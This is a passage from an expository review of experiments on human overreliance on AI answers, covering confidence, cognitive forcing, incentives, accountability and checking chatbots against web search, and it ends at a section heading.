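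An earlier study by an overlapping team had more favourable results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant.

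People in the earlier study did not become measurably worse at answering the questions the model got wrong, whereas people in the later study seemed to. This may be because the earlier study used only questions that were hard for the model and usually hard for people too, so people had fewer correct answers to lose. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since these results come from only 122 questions, one model and people without special expertise. In both studies, people gained more from the AI's right answers than from the chance to correct its wrong ones.

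Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into subtasks, which helped people on some factual and reading questions but not on any of the three deception datasets. The model tended to divide up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so a person could answer every question correctly and still miss the problem.

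Having people review only the answers the AI is unsure about may not help much. In Xu and colleagues' study, choosing between the AI and the human answer by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the deception tasks, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was not a useful guide to which answers needed checking.

### Whether people know how well they are doing

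People decide when to check partly by how confident they feel, and AI can raise their confidence more than their accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's first study, average confidence was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among people with the chatbot. Overall accuracy rose only from 45.8% to 51%, because the chatbot was wrong so often. Both groups were overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 points for people working alone and 26 for people with the chatbot. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the others.

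In Study 3, people rated their confidence after every puzzle and were just as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of having solved the puzzle. People therefore had some reason to recheck answers they felt unsure about, but feeling sure was not a good reason to skip the check.

The film questions produced a much larger gap. In the group without AI or stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and people got 28% of the answers right, so on average they had a good sense of how little they knew. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. A specific answer such as a colour or a hairstyle no longer felt like a guess, so participants lost most of their own sense of when they might be wrong.

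An AI's expressed confidence may also influence how confident its users are. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on self-assessment with AI, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

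An experiment with a more ordinary task shows that people can improve their work and still overlook something important. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Participants could request a plan written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly removed a key step. Participants requested it 81% of the time.

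People who took the advice wrote plans containing 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it. But only 15.2% of the plans by people who took the advice included the step it had left out, compared with 30.5% of the plans by people who declined it. The advice seemed to make people's plans fuller while making them less likely to think of what it left out. Someone marking the plans by length or general quality would probably have preferred those by people who took the advice, even though they more often lacked that step.

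Because people chose whether to take the advice, those who declined it may already have been better planners. The researchers also used GPT-4 to score the plans, and few people in either group included the missing step. The experiment took place in early 2024, when one in three participants had never used such a tool. Its results are therefore suggestive, but they don't measure how often today's users miss omissions.

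Among people who took the advice, those who began with more confidence in their own planning produced slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined it, more confident people tended to produce more complete plans, but this result was too uncertain to establish that they judged themselves well. In a second study of 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who saw the advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, which supports the idea that AI can make people feel more capable without making them better at checking its output.

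### When errors are rarer and deferring makes sense

The chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong half the time, and the one in the film experiments was almost always wrong. For the complementarity study, the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time. Most people would soon abandon an AI this unreliable if they knew its error rate, so the total harm in these experiments is weak evidence of the harm in normal use.

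In the puzzle experiment, people solved 71.0% of puzzles when the chatbot was right, 31.5% when it was wrong, and 45.8% when they worked alone. If the first two rates stayed the same whatever the chatbot's error rate, people using a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time would solve about 69%. They would solve more puzzles with the chatbot than alone until it was wrong about 64% of the time.

Even the people in Study 1 therefore benefited from the chatbot on average. People with bonuses and feedback in Study 3 did not, because they were better at solving puzzles unaided. They solved 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it. The chatbot stopped helping them once it was wrong about 47% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy.

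Checking can still be useful when the average is good. If half of the answers are wrong and a few seconds of arithmetic can expose an error, almost anyone who cares about the result should check. The participants did not know that half were wrong, and those without feedback had to discover it from the answers themselves.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people discover that an AI's answers are wrong. In four experiments, people answered science, logic and probability questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. The AI adviser argued for answers the researchers had assigned, which were always right for some people, always wrong for others and right half the time for the rest.

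When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, helpful AI advisers persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for helpful advisers and 48% for consistently wrong ones. People could not reliably tell when an adviser was always wrong, even though the instructions warned them that it might not always be correct.

In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback after every conversation, yet after four conversations, an AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 61% of the time on a fifth question. They had been especially unsure about that question, and the AI was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant might mislead people less. But if people without feedback cannot detect an AI that is wrong every time, they are unlikely to notice when a normally good one becomes slightly worse.

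The high error rates in these experiments may also have raised catch rates. In Shaw and Nave's third study, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so feedback soon gave people reason to doubt it. If only one answer in 50 had been wrong, the same feedback would mostly have confirmed that the chatbot was right. In the visual searches described earlier, such confirmation made people more likely to miss rare targets. The 42.3% override rate may therefore be higher than bonuses and feedback would produce with a reliable AI. None of these experiments tested that directly, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when AI advice is usually right.

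The tasks were also artificial, though in different ways. Many of the puzzle participants did not check the answers, although they could have worked out every one. The film participants had no way to work out the colour of a turtle, and their mistake was to answer without being able to check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked the answers up. Outside an experiment, people can often open a source, ask a colleague or try the answer on a small case, and they have more reason to do so when their job depends on the result than when they are risking 10 cents.

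People may also know much more about their own work than about trick puzzles or obscure films. But most participants in these experiments judged one short answer at a time, while someone at work may have a 20-page report to read and a client waiting for it.

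## Experiments on making people think before they accept an answer

In the puzzle and film experiments, people could read the AI's answer before settling on their own. With the habit of making their own attempt first, people have an answer before they read the AI's and can see where the two conflict.

But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and a person working alone would get 70% right, both of the questions the AI gets right and of those it gets wrong.

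| | AI right (950) | AI wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer right | 665, no conflict | 35, conflict |
| Person's first answer wrong | 285, conflict | 15, with or without a conflict |

The person would see at least 320 conflicts, and the AI would be right in 285 of them. Checking every conflict would expose at least 35 of the AI's 50 errors without checking the answers that matched. But a person who always kept their own answer would be right 70% of the time, instead of the 95% they would get by always accepting the AI's. As the AI improves, a conflict becomes less likely to reveal an AI error. If the AI were wrong on 200 questions, the person would be right in at least 140 of about 400 conflicts. The example is also optimistic, because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people, who may then make the same mistake and see no conflict.

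The attempt also takes time, including on the many questions the AI gets right. If writing down an expectation takes two minutes and raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%, then by the earlier rule for when a check is worth the time, it saves time when p × 0.2 × L is more than 2, where p is the chance that the AI is wrong and L is the minutes lost to an uncaught error. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, an uncaught error would have to waste more than 500 minutes for the attempt to save time.

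### Clinging to a first answer, or splitting the difference

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "incorrect self-reliance" for keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams gave an answer and then saw answers from two AIs. When a team was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. Asking a second chatbot to settle a disagreement with the first can therefore entrench a person's mistake if the second one makes the same mistake.

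When an AI gives people a numerical estimate, they often settle on a number between it and their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, people moved on average about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's, whether this made their assessment better or worse. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people saw advice from two AIs and gave their own first forecast about 35% of the weight in their final one. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, but it doesn't check either one or explain why they differ. If a person correctly estimates 30% and the AI's estimate is 70% because it misread the image, a final answer of 50% contains half the AI's error.

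Large disagreements deserve the most investigation, but people may dismiss them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people gave less weight to advice that was further from their first judgement. It also cites an exception, in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first.

### The first cognitive forcing experiment with AI

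Cognitive forcing adds a step to a task to make people think before they can accept an answer. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

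The researchers tried three forcing designs. In the first, people answered alone and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other people either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

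| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer helps more than a 30-second pause.

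Overall accuracy barely changed, although people did much better when the AI was wrong. Judging by the figures in the table, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. The five-point loss is uncertain because it is calculated from an overall difference that was not statistically significant. But we would expect some loss if people sometimes stick to a wrong first answer.

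Reports of the experiment, such as Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, often mention that people disliked being forced to think, but the dislike was fairly mild. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at an average of 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust in it at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people found the forcing designs more complex. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

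Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to test whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On questions where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, but this increase was not significant. Both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to remove, rising from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. People who dislike hard thinking may therefore gain nearly as much as others on a simple judgement, but less on one that takes several steps.

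### Later trials, with longer texts and language models

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on the kind of output language models produce for office work. In five writing tasks, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

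People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who considered a changed step. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions, so the conclusion by Ghosh and colleagues that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong. Their further analysis also provides evidence against it. After they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people with the assumption questions had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with people who had none.

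People rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. More encouragingly, interviews with another 12 people showed that the questions often led them back to source material they had skipped. All the participants had read the AI's plan and draft before the questions began, so the experiment does not show whether asking them to plan the task themselves first would have worked better.

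Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had seven documents of uneven quality and either 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned when each person could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on their trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

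| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than people who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better, but none of the differences between groups was significant by itself. The experiment still establishes that the best time for help depends on how much time people have, so someone with a deadline in ten minutes may do worse by starting alone.

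Starting without the chatbot gave people a somewhat better grasp of the documents when they had enough time. Afterwards, people who never had the chatbot could summarise more of the documents from memory than people who had it throughout (scores of 2.99 and 2.03), and they judged the documents' trustworthiness better (44% and 34% correct). People who got the chatbot late fell in between on both measures, and their essays were less one-sided than those of people who never had it. For example, eight of them had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot, then added arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

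None of this measures how many AI errors people would catch, because the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's replies and found none when testing it. In the task closest to checking, people judged whether eight statements about the documents were right or wrong, and the timing of the chatbot made no significant difference. Zhi and colleagues cite two earlier trials that favoured late help, though neither was about catching errors. In one, students learned more from an AI's explanation of a maths problem after trying it themselves. In the other, writers had more original ideas when the help came late.

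Instead of attempting an answer first, people can read the source before the AI's summary of it. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summary first. When they had read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. Reading the source first would protect people from a misleading summary, but someone who has already read all the reviews has little need for a summary.

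### Experts who judge before or after the computer

A trial with doctors gives little support to the idea that experts should always answer before consulting AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors up to six difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Twenty-seven doctors could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first assessed each case with ordinary resources, then consulted the AI and could revise their assessments.

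Doctors who had the AI first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference was not significant, with a plausible range from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about 8 points in favour of having the AI first. Doctors who had the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

Answering first and then consulting the AI was still much better than having no AI. The doctors who answered first averaged 75% before they consulted the AI. After they consulted it, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so doctors would have done well by following it. A trial like this shows how much doctors lose by answering first when the AI is good, but it provides little evidence about how many of the AI's errors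 they would catch.

The doctors who answered first pasted their assessments into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers had influenced it. If an AI repeats a person's mistake, the two answers will match and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. People who want an independent second answer should therefore leave their own out of the prompt until the AI has replied.

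*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* describes two ways for radiologists to use AI. With a "concurrent reader", they can see the AI's results while interpreting a scan. With a "second reader", they turn the AI on only after reading the scan themselves. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of studies on finding nodules in lung scans, found two that compared these methods. Radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan before seeing the AI's results, but they took longer. The reviewers thought concurrent reading was more feasible for busy radiologists. Whether the improvement is worth the extra time depends on the harm from a missed nodule and on what else the radiologist could do with that time.

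How much a first judgement protects people from an AI's mistakes probably depends on how good that judgement is. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans with and without an AI that sometimes flagged aneurysms that were not there. On the scans with these false flags, inexperienced readers correctly saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The researchers did not compare judging a scan before and after seeing the AI's answer, but a novice who judges first will often have only a weak opinion to compare with the AI's.

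Rules about when people see the AI's output can also fail in ordinary work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists' worklists showed whether the AI had tagged an examination as "normal" before they opened it. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the software with AI support, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because this made it easier to discuss cases with colleagues. The readings in the other software appeared to be done without AI, but those radiologists already knew that the AI had not tagged the examinations as normal.

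### Paying people to think

Accepting an AI's answer takes less work than finding one, and most jobs pay the same either way. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, worked out how this encourages overreliance even in a rational person. Suppose someone gains γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If the person would be right with probability P_H and the AI with probability P_AI, accepting the AI's answer pays when

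**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).**

Someone who earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of thinking at 1 penny should accept the AI's answer even if the AI is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than they are. This acceptable gap shrinks as more depends on the answer. It grows when someone else suffers the consequences of a mistake, because β is then close to zero for the person deciding.

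To test a remedy, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. An image-recognition model suggested an answer for each and showed how confident it was. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they solved the image themselves when the model's confidence was low.

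| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer answers without trying to solve the image themselves, but accuracy changed by only about one point. This was partly because some people claimed to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The rate of such matching answers was 38% among people who could earn a bonus on every image and 17% among people who had nothing to gain from doing this. Some matches were presumably honest agreement, but the higher rate suggests that people were copying.

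The targeted bonus directed people's effort to where it was useful, and they gained more than seven points on images that people tend to judge better than the AI. It also slowed them down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 right answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus and about 16 with no bonus. The targeted bonus is therefore useful where a wrong answer does more harm than an unfinished one. It also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, but the AI in the deception tasks described earlier was about as confident when wrong as when right.

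These bonuses rewarded effort. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, bonuses for correct answers, combined with instant feedback, had a larger effect. In the film experiments, small stakes did little to stop people trusting the AI.

### Holding people responsible

Employers may find it easier to hold staff accountable for errors than to pay them to think. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 people on "AI complacency", their term for employees knowingly neglecting to check AI output. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted information the participants had been given, for example by claiming that the shop was open 24 hours a day. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while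 others read that a basic check would do and that no manager would look.

Le and Kunz offer fairly indirect evidence for their conclusion that low accountability is the main driver of complacency. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and people who reported more complacency accepted more of the false posts. Once the analysis included complacency, accountability had no significant effect of its own on what people accepted. The analysis also used people's ratings of how accountable they felt, as well as the instructions they were randomly assigned. As with the airline pilots described earlier, careful people may both feel more responsible and check more.

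A second experiment, with 160 retail workers, found the same indirect pattern using a report that contained made-up customer praise for a product's colours. In later experiments on working conditions, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complex and people imagined having other urgent work. This fits the finding from the flight simulations that competing tasks draw attention away from the gauges.

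In the last experiment, some participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedures, and others read that it would judge them on how their decisions turned out. More complacent people were more inclined to trust wrong AI output in the first group, but not in the second. If this holds in real offices, having staff sign a form to say they reviewed the output may do less good than tracing errors back to the people who approved them. However, the experiment measured what people said they were inclined to do in an imagined job. Employers can also judge staff on results only if someone eventually discovers the errors.

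### Using these methods alone, and over time

People can write down their own answer first, or read the source before the summary, without anyone's help. For many tasks a quick version may be enough, such as noting the expected size of a total or the three points a summary should mention. Enforcing a delay or hiding the answer requires a tool, although people can usually turn off a tool they installed themselves. Bonuses, accountability and extra time have to come from an employer. Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that requiring people to start on their own could make the work worse if they don't get extra time.

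The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may tolerate tools that slow them down, while consumers usually abandon such tools. The same article describes one possible compromise, a system from Buçinca's group that asks questions to estimate how much a person will rely on the AI and intervenes more if necessary.

No one knows whether any of these effects last. Participants typically finished in 12 minutes in Holstein and colleagues' experiment and in 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and the doctors worked for an hour. Over months, people might get quicker at making a useful first attempt. They might also start typing any guess to get past the step, much as some people in the bonus experiment copied the AI's answer to get paid.

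Someone who keeps up the habit can find out whether it is worth the trouble by saving their first answers and investigating any conflicts with the AI's. After a few weeks, they will know how often the AI was wrong and they were right. Catching a handful of serious errors would justify many two-minute attempts. If nearly every conflict turns out to be their own mistake, they may do better to use that time for a different kind of check or for learning the subject.

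## Experiments on web search, source checking and explanations

When a person's answer conflicts with an AI's, they usually need evidence from elsewhere to find out which is right. They can look for it before or after asking the AI, or rely on the explanation and links the AI supplies.

### One question, three ways of checking

Suppose a delivery firm asks an AI which of two cars has more cargo space per inch of length with the back seats folded. Car A is 190 inches long and holds 90 cubic feet with the seats folded and 47 with them up. Car B is 180 inches long and holds 80 cubic feet with the seats folded. Car A is the better choice, with 0.47 cubic feet per inch to Car B's 0.44. But the AI uses the seats-up figure for Car A, gets 0.25 and recommends Car B.

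A buyer who searches before asking the AI finds two figures for Car A in the maker's specifications and learns that cargo space depends on the seats. The AI's recommendation then surprises the buyer, who can see where the 47 came from. The buyer would miss the error only after misreading the specifications in the same way.

A buyer who asks the AI and then searches (search-then-verify) can find the same page, but already has the AI's number in mind. If a search for Car A's cargo space brings up "47 cubic feet", the buyer may take this as confirmation and stop. Searching for the cargo space with the seats folded is a better check, because the wording comes from the original question instead of the AI's answer.

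A buyer who reads only the AI's explanation sees 47 divided by 190 and 80 divided by 180, and both divisions are right. The buyer will notice the error only if the explanation mentions that the 47 was measured with the seats up, or if the buyer wonders why a longer car holds so much less. A link to the specifications would help only if the buyer opened it and looked for the right row.

### Speed and accuracy

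The example is based on a real mistake. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to compare five pairs of cars on this measure, using either a search engine or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tool tended to give the figure with the seats up.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
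|---|---|---|
| Average time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last pair | 93% | 47% |

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked it a single question about the last pair. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and they all chose the wrong car. The other seven got the right answer and chose correctly. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again. Eleven people asked four or more questions and all chose correctly, but the tool had answered all their questions correctly, so they had no error to catch. People with the AI tool rated its results no less reliable than people with the search engine rated theirs.

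Using the search engine took 1.8 minutes longer per pair and raised accuracy on the difficult pair by 46 percentage points. If one question in 20 is of the kind that the AI tends to get wrong, the slower method saves time overall when a wrong choice wastes more than about 78 minutes (1.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.46)). A wrong choice is likely to waste that much time when someone is buying a car, but not when they are settling a bet. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an AI would make this mistake now. Its findings about how people responded to a wrong figure are more likely to still apply.

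In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted in red any measurement to which the AI had assigned a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the difficult pair was 26% without highlighting and between 53% and 58% with it, mostly because people asked again about the highlighted figures. But the researchers had made sure the tool had the correct measurements whenever someone asked a second time. The result shows that people will check a number if it is highlighted. Whether an AI can highlight the right numbers is a separate question, and the deception tasks described earlier give some reason to doubt that it can.

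### People who have both a chatbot and a search engine

Most people can use both a chatbot and a search engine. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half the answers were wrong. People could click a button to see Google results for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. This is better evidence than asking people whether they cross-check.

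Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two people opened pages other than AI tools on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference, evidently because wrong answers did not look wrong enough to prompt a search.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who visited more web pages were not significantly more likely to find the right answer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking once they found a single page that agreed with the chatbot, much as the buyer might stop at "47 cubic feet". The questions were also unusually hard to answer by searching, because the researchers had chosen ones on which online sources conflict. When asked what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right,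 the chatbot wrongly answered 2000, when Estonia gave access a legal basis. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a right. Someone could read several accurate pages and still choose 2000, so the failure was partly due to the question. A car's dimensions are easier to settle, which may be why searchers did so well in the earlier experiment.

Results for combining the tools were more favourable in a trial with Chinese vocational students. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use ChatGPT, the Bing search engine or both. They tracked the students' eye movements during two similar tasks, the first of which was about online shops' after-sales rules.

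| | ChatGPT only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for both tasks | 24.2 minutes | 29.1 minutes | 26.8 minutes |
| Share of viewing time on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to check across sources | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Score on the second task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with both ChatGPT and a search engine finished sooner than those with only the search engine and did better on the second task. Students with only ChatGPT trusted their tool most and scored lowest. Part of the gap in scores comes from the study's design. The researchers told everyone to verify claims, but students with only ChatGPT could not open outside pages, and scores depended partly on the quality of sources. For these students, "checking across sources" meant asking ChatGPT for a second source. The researchers planted no errors, so the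 scores don't measure how often students caught them.

The students could also use the two tools in any order. Neither this trial nor the one by Yazan and colleagues compared searching before asking the AI with searching afterwards. The case for searching first therefore rests on the experiments in which people made their own attempt and on reasoning like that in the car example.

### What people learn along the way

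Searching may also leave people better prepared to judge later answers. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from AI summaries or ordinary search results and then wrote advice about it. Those who used AI developed shallower knowledge. According to *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* in Science News Explores, this held even when both groups received identical facts, so the difference was not simply due to search providing more information.

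Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who search have to choose sources, compare them and put the pieces together, while an AI summary does this for them. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from rated the AI-based advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

These participants had little reason to care about the topics, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with something at stake might question a summary more closely. The experiments also did not ask anyone to find errors. Still, someone who has compared several pages on boiler repair probably has more knowledge for checking an AI's next answer about boilers than someone who has read one summary. This benefit is worth very little for a question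 that will never come up again.

### Lateral reading

Searching helps only if people can tell good pages from bad ones. Professional fact-checkers use lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it before spending time on it. Less practised readers tend to stay on the page and judge it by its appearance.

People can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. In a trial described in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers in an urban district gave six one-hour lessons over three months as part of a government course. Students who received the lessons became significantly better at judging whether online material was credible. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that an online course also taught college students to evaluate sources.

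Both courses were about websites. An AI's answer differs because it may combine a dozen pages and has no author whose reputation the reader can look up. Lateral reading still works on the pages an AI cites. For example, if a health claim rests on an institute with a neutral name, a quick search may reveal that a supplement company funds the institute.

But an AI can use a trustworthy source incorrectly. In the car example, the maker's page is reliable and does contain the 47, so a reader who checks only the source's reputation would approve the wrong answer. Readers also need to check the cited passage.

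### When two sources share one error

One objection to search-then-verify is that search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, so someone who checks a chatbot against the summary may be comparing two AI systems that draw on the same pages. Yazan and colleagues found that chatbots and AI search summaries tended to fail on the same questions. For example, both were asked which investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. No such investment existed, but both tended to confuse similar investments with it.

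Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of questions, and a second source agrees with 95% of its right answers. If the second source repeats 5% of the wrong answers, agreement lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 0.6%. If it repeats 60% of them because both draw on the same material, the chance falls only to about 6.6%. The reader sees the same agreement in both cases and may feel equally reassured.

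Ordinary web pages also copy from one another, so this problem is older than AI summaries. One question in the experiment was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher, so someone who skipped every AI summary could still find support for the chatbot's wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

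A second source is most useful when its information comes independently of the first. For example, a reader can check a legal claim against the statute, a company's reported profits against its accounts, and a claim about a car against the maker's specifications. When three news sites repeat one press release, the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right overall, so Yazan and colleagues propose checking one AI with another. But in their analysis, the same person did no better on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several tools. Using other AI tools made no significant difference when the chatbot was wrong, so a second AI seems to have helped mainly by confirming answers that were already right.

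The search engines in these experiments also showed fewer AI summaries than the ones most people use. Ma and colleagues' version of Bing showed none, and Yazan and colleagues' button opened a Google page without them, although participants could switch to one that had them. The results may therefore make web search look better than it is for people who read only the summary at the top.

### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

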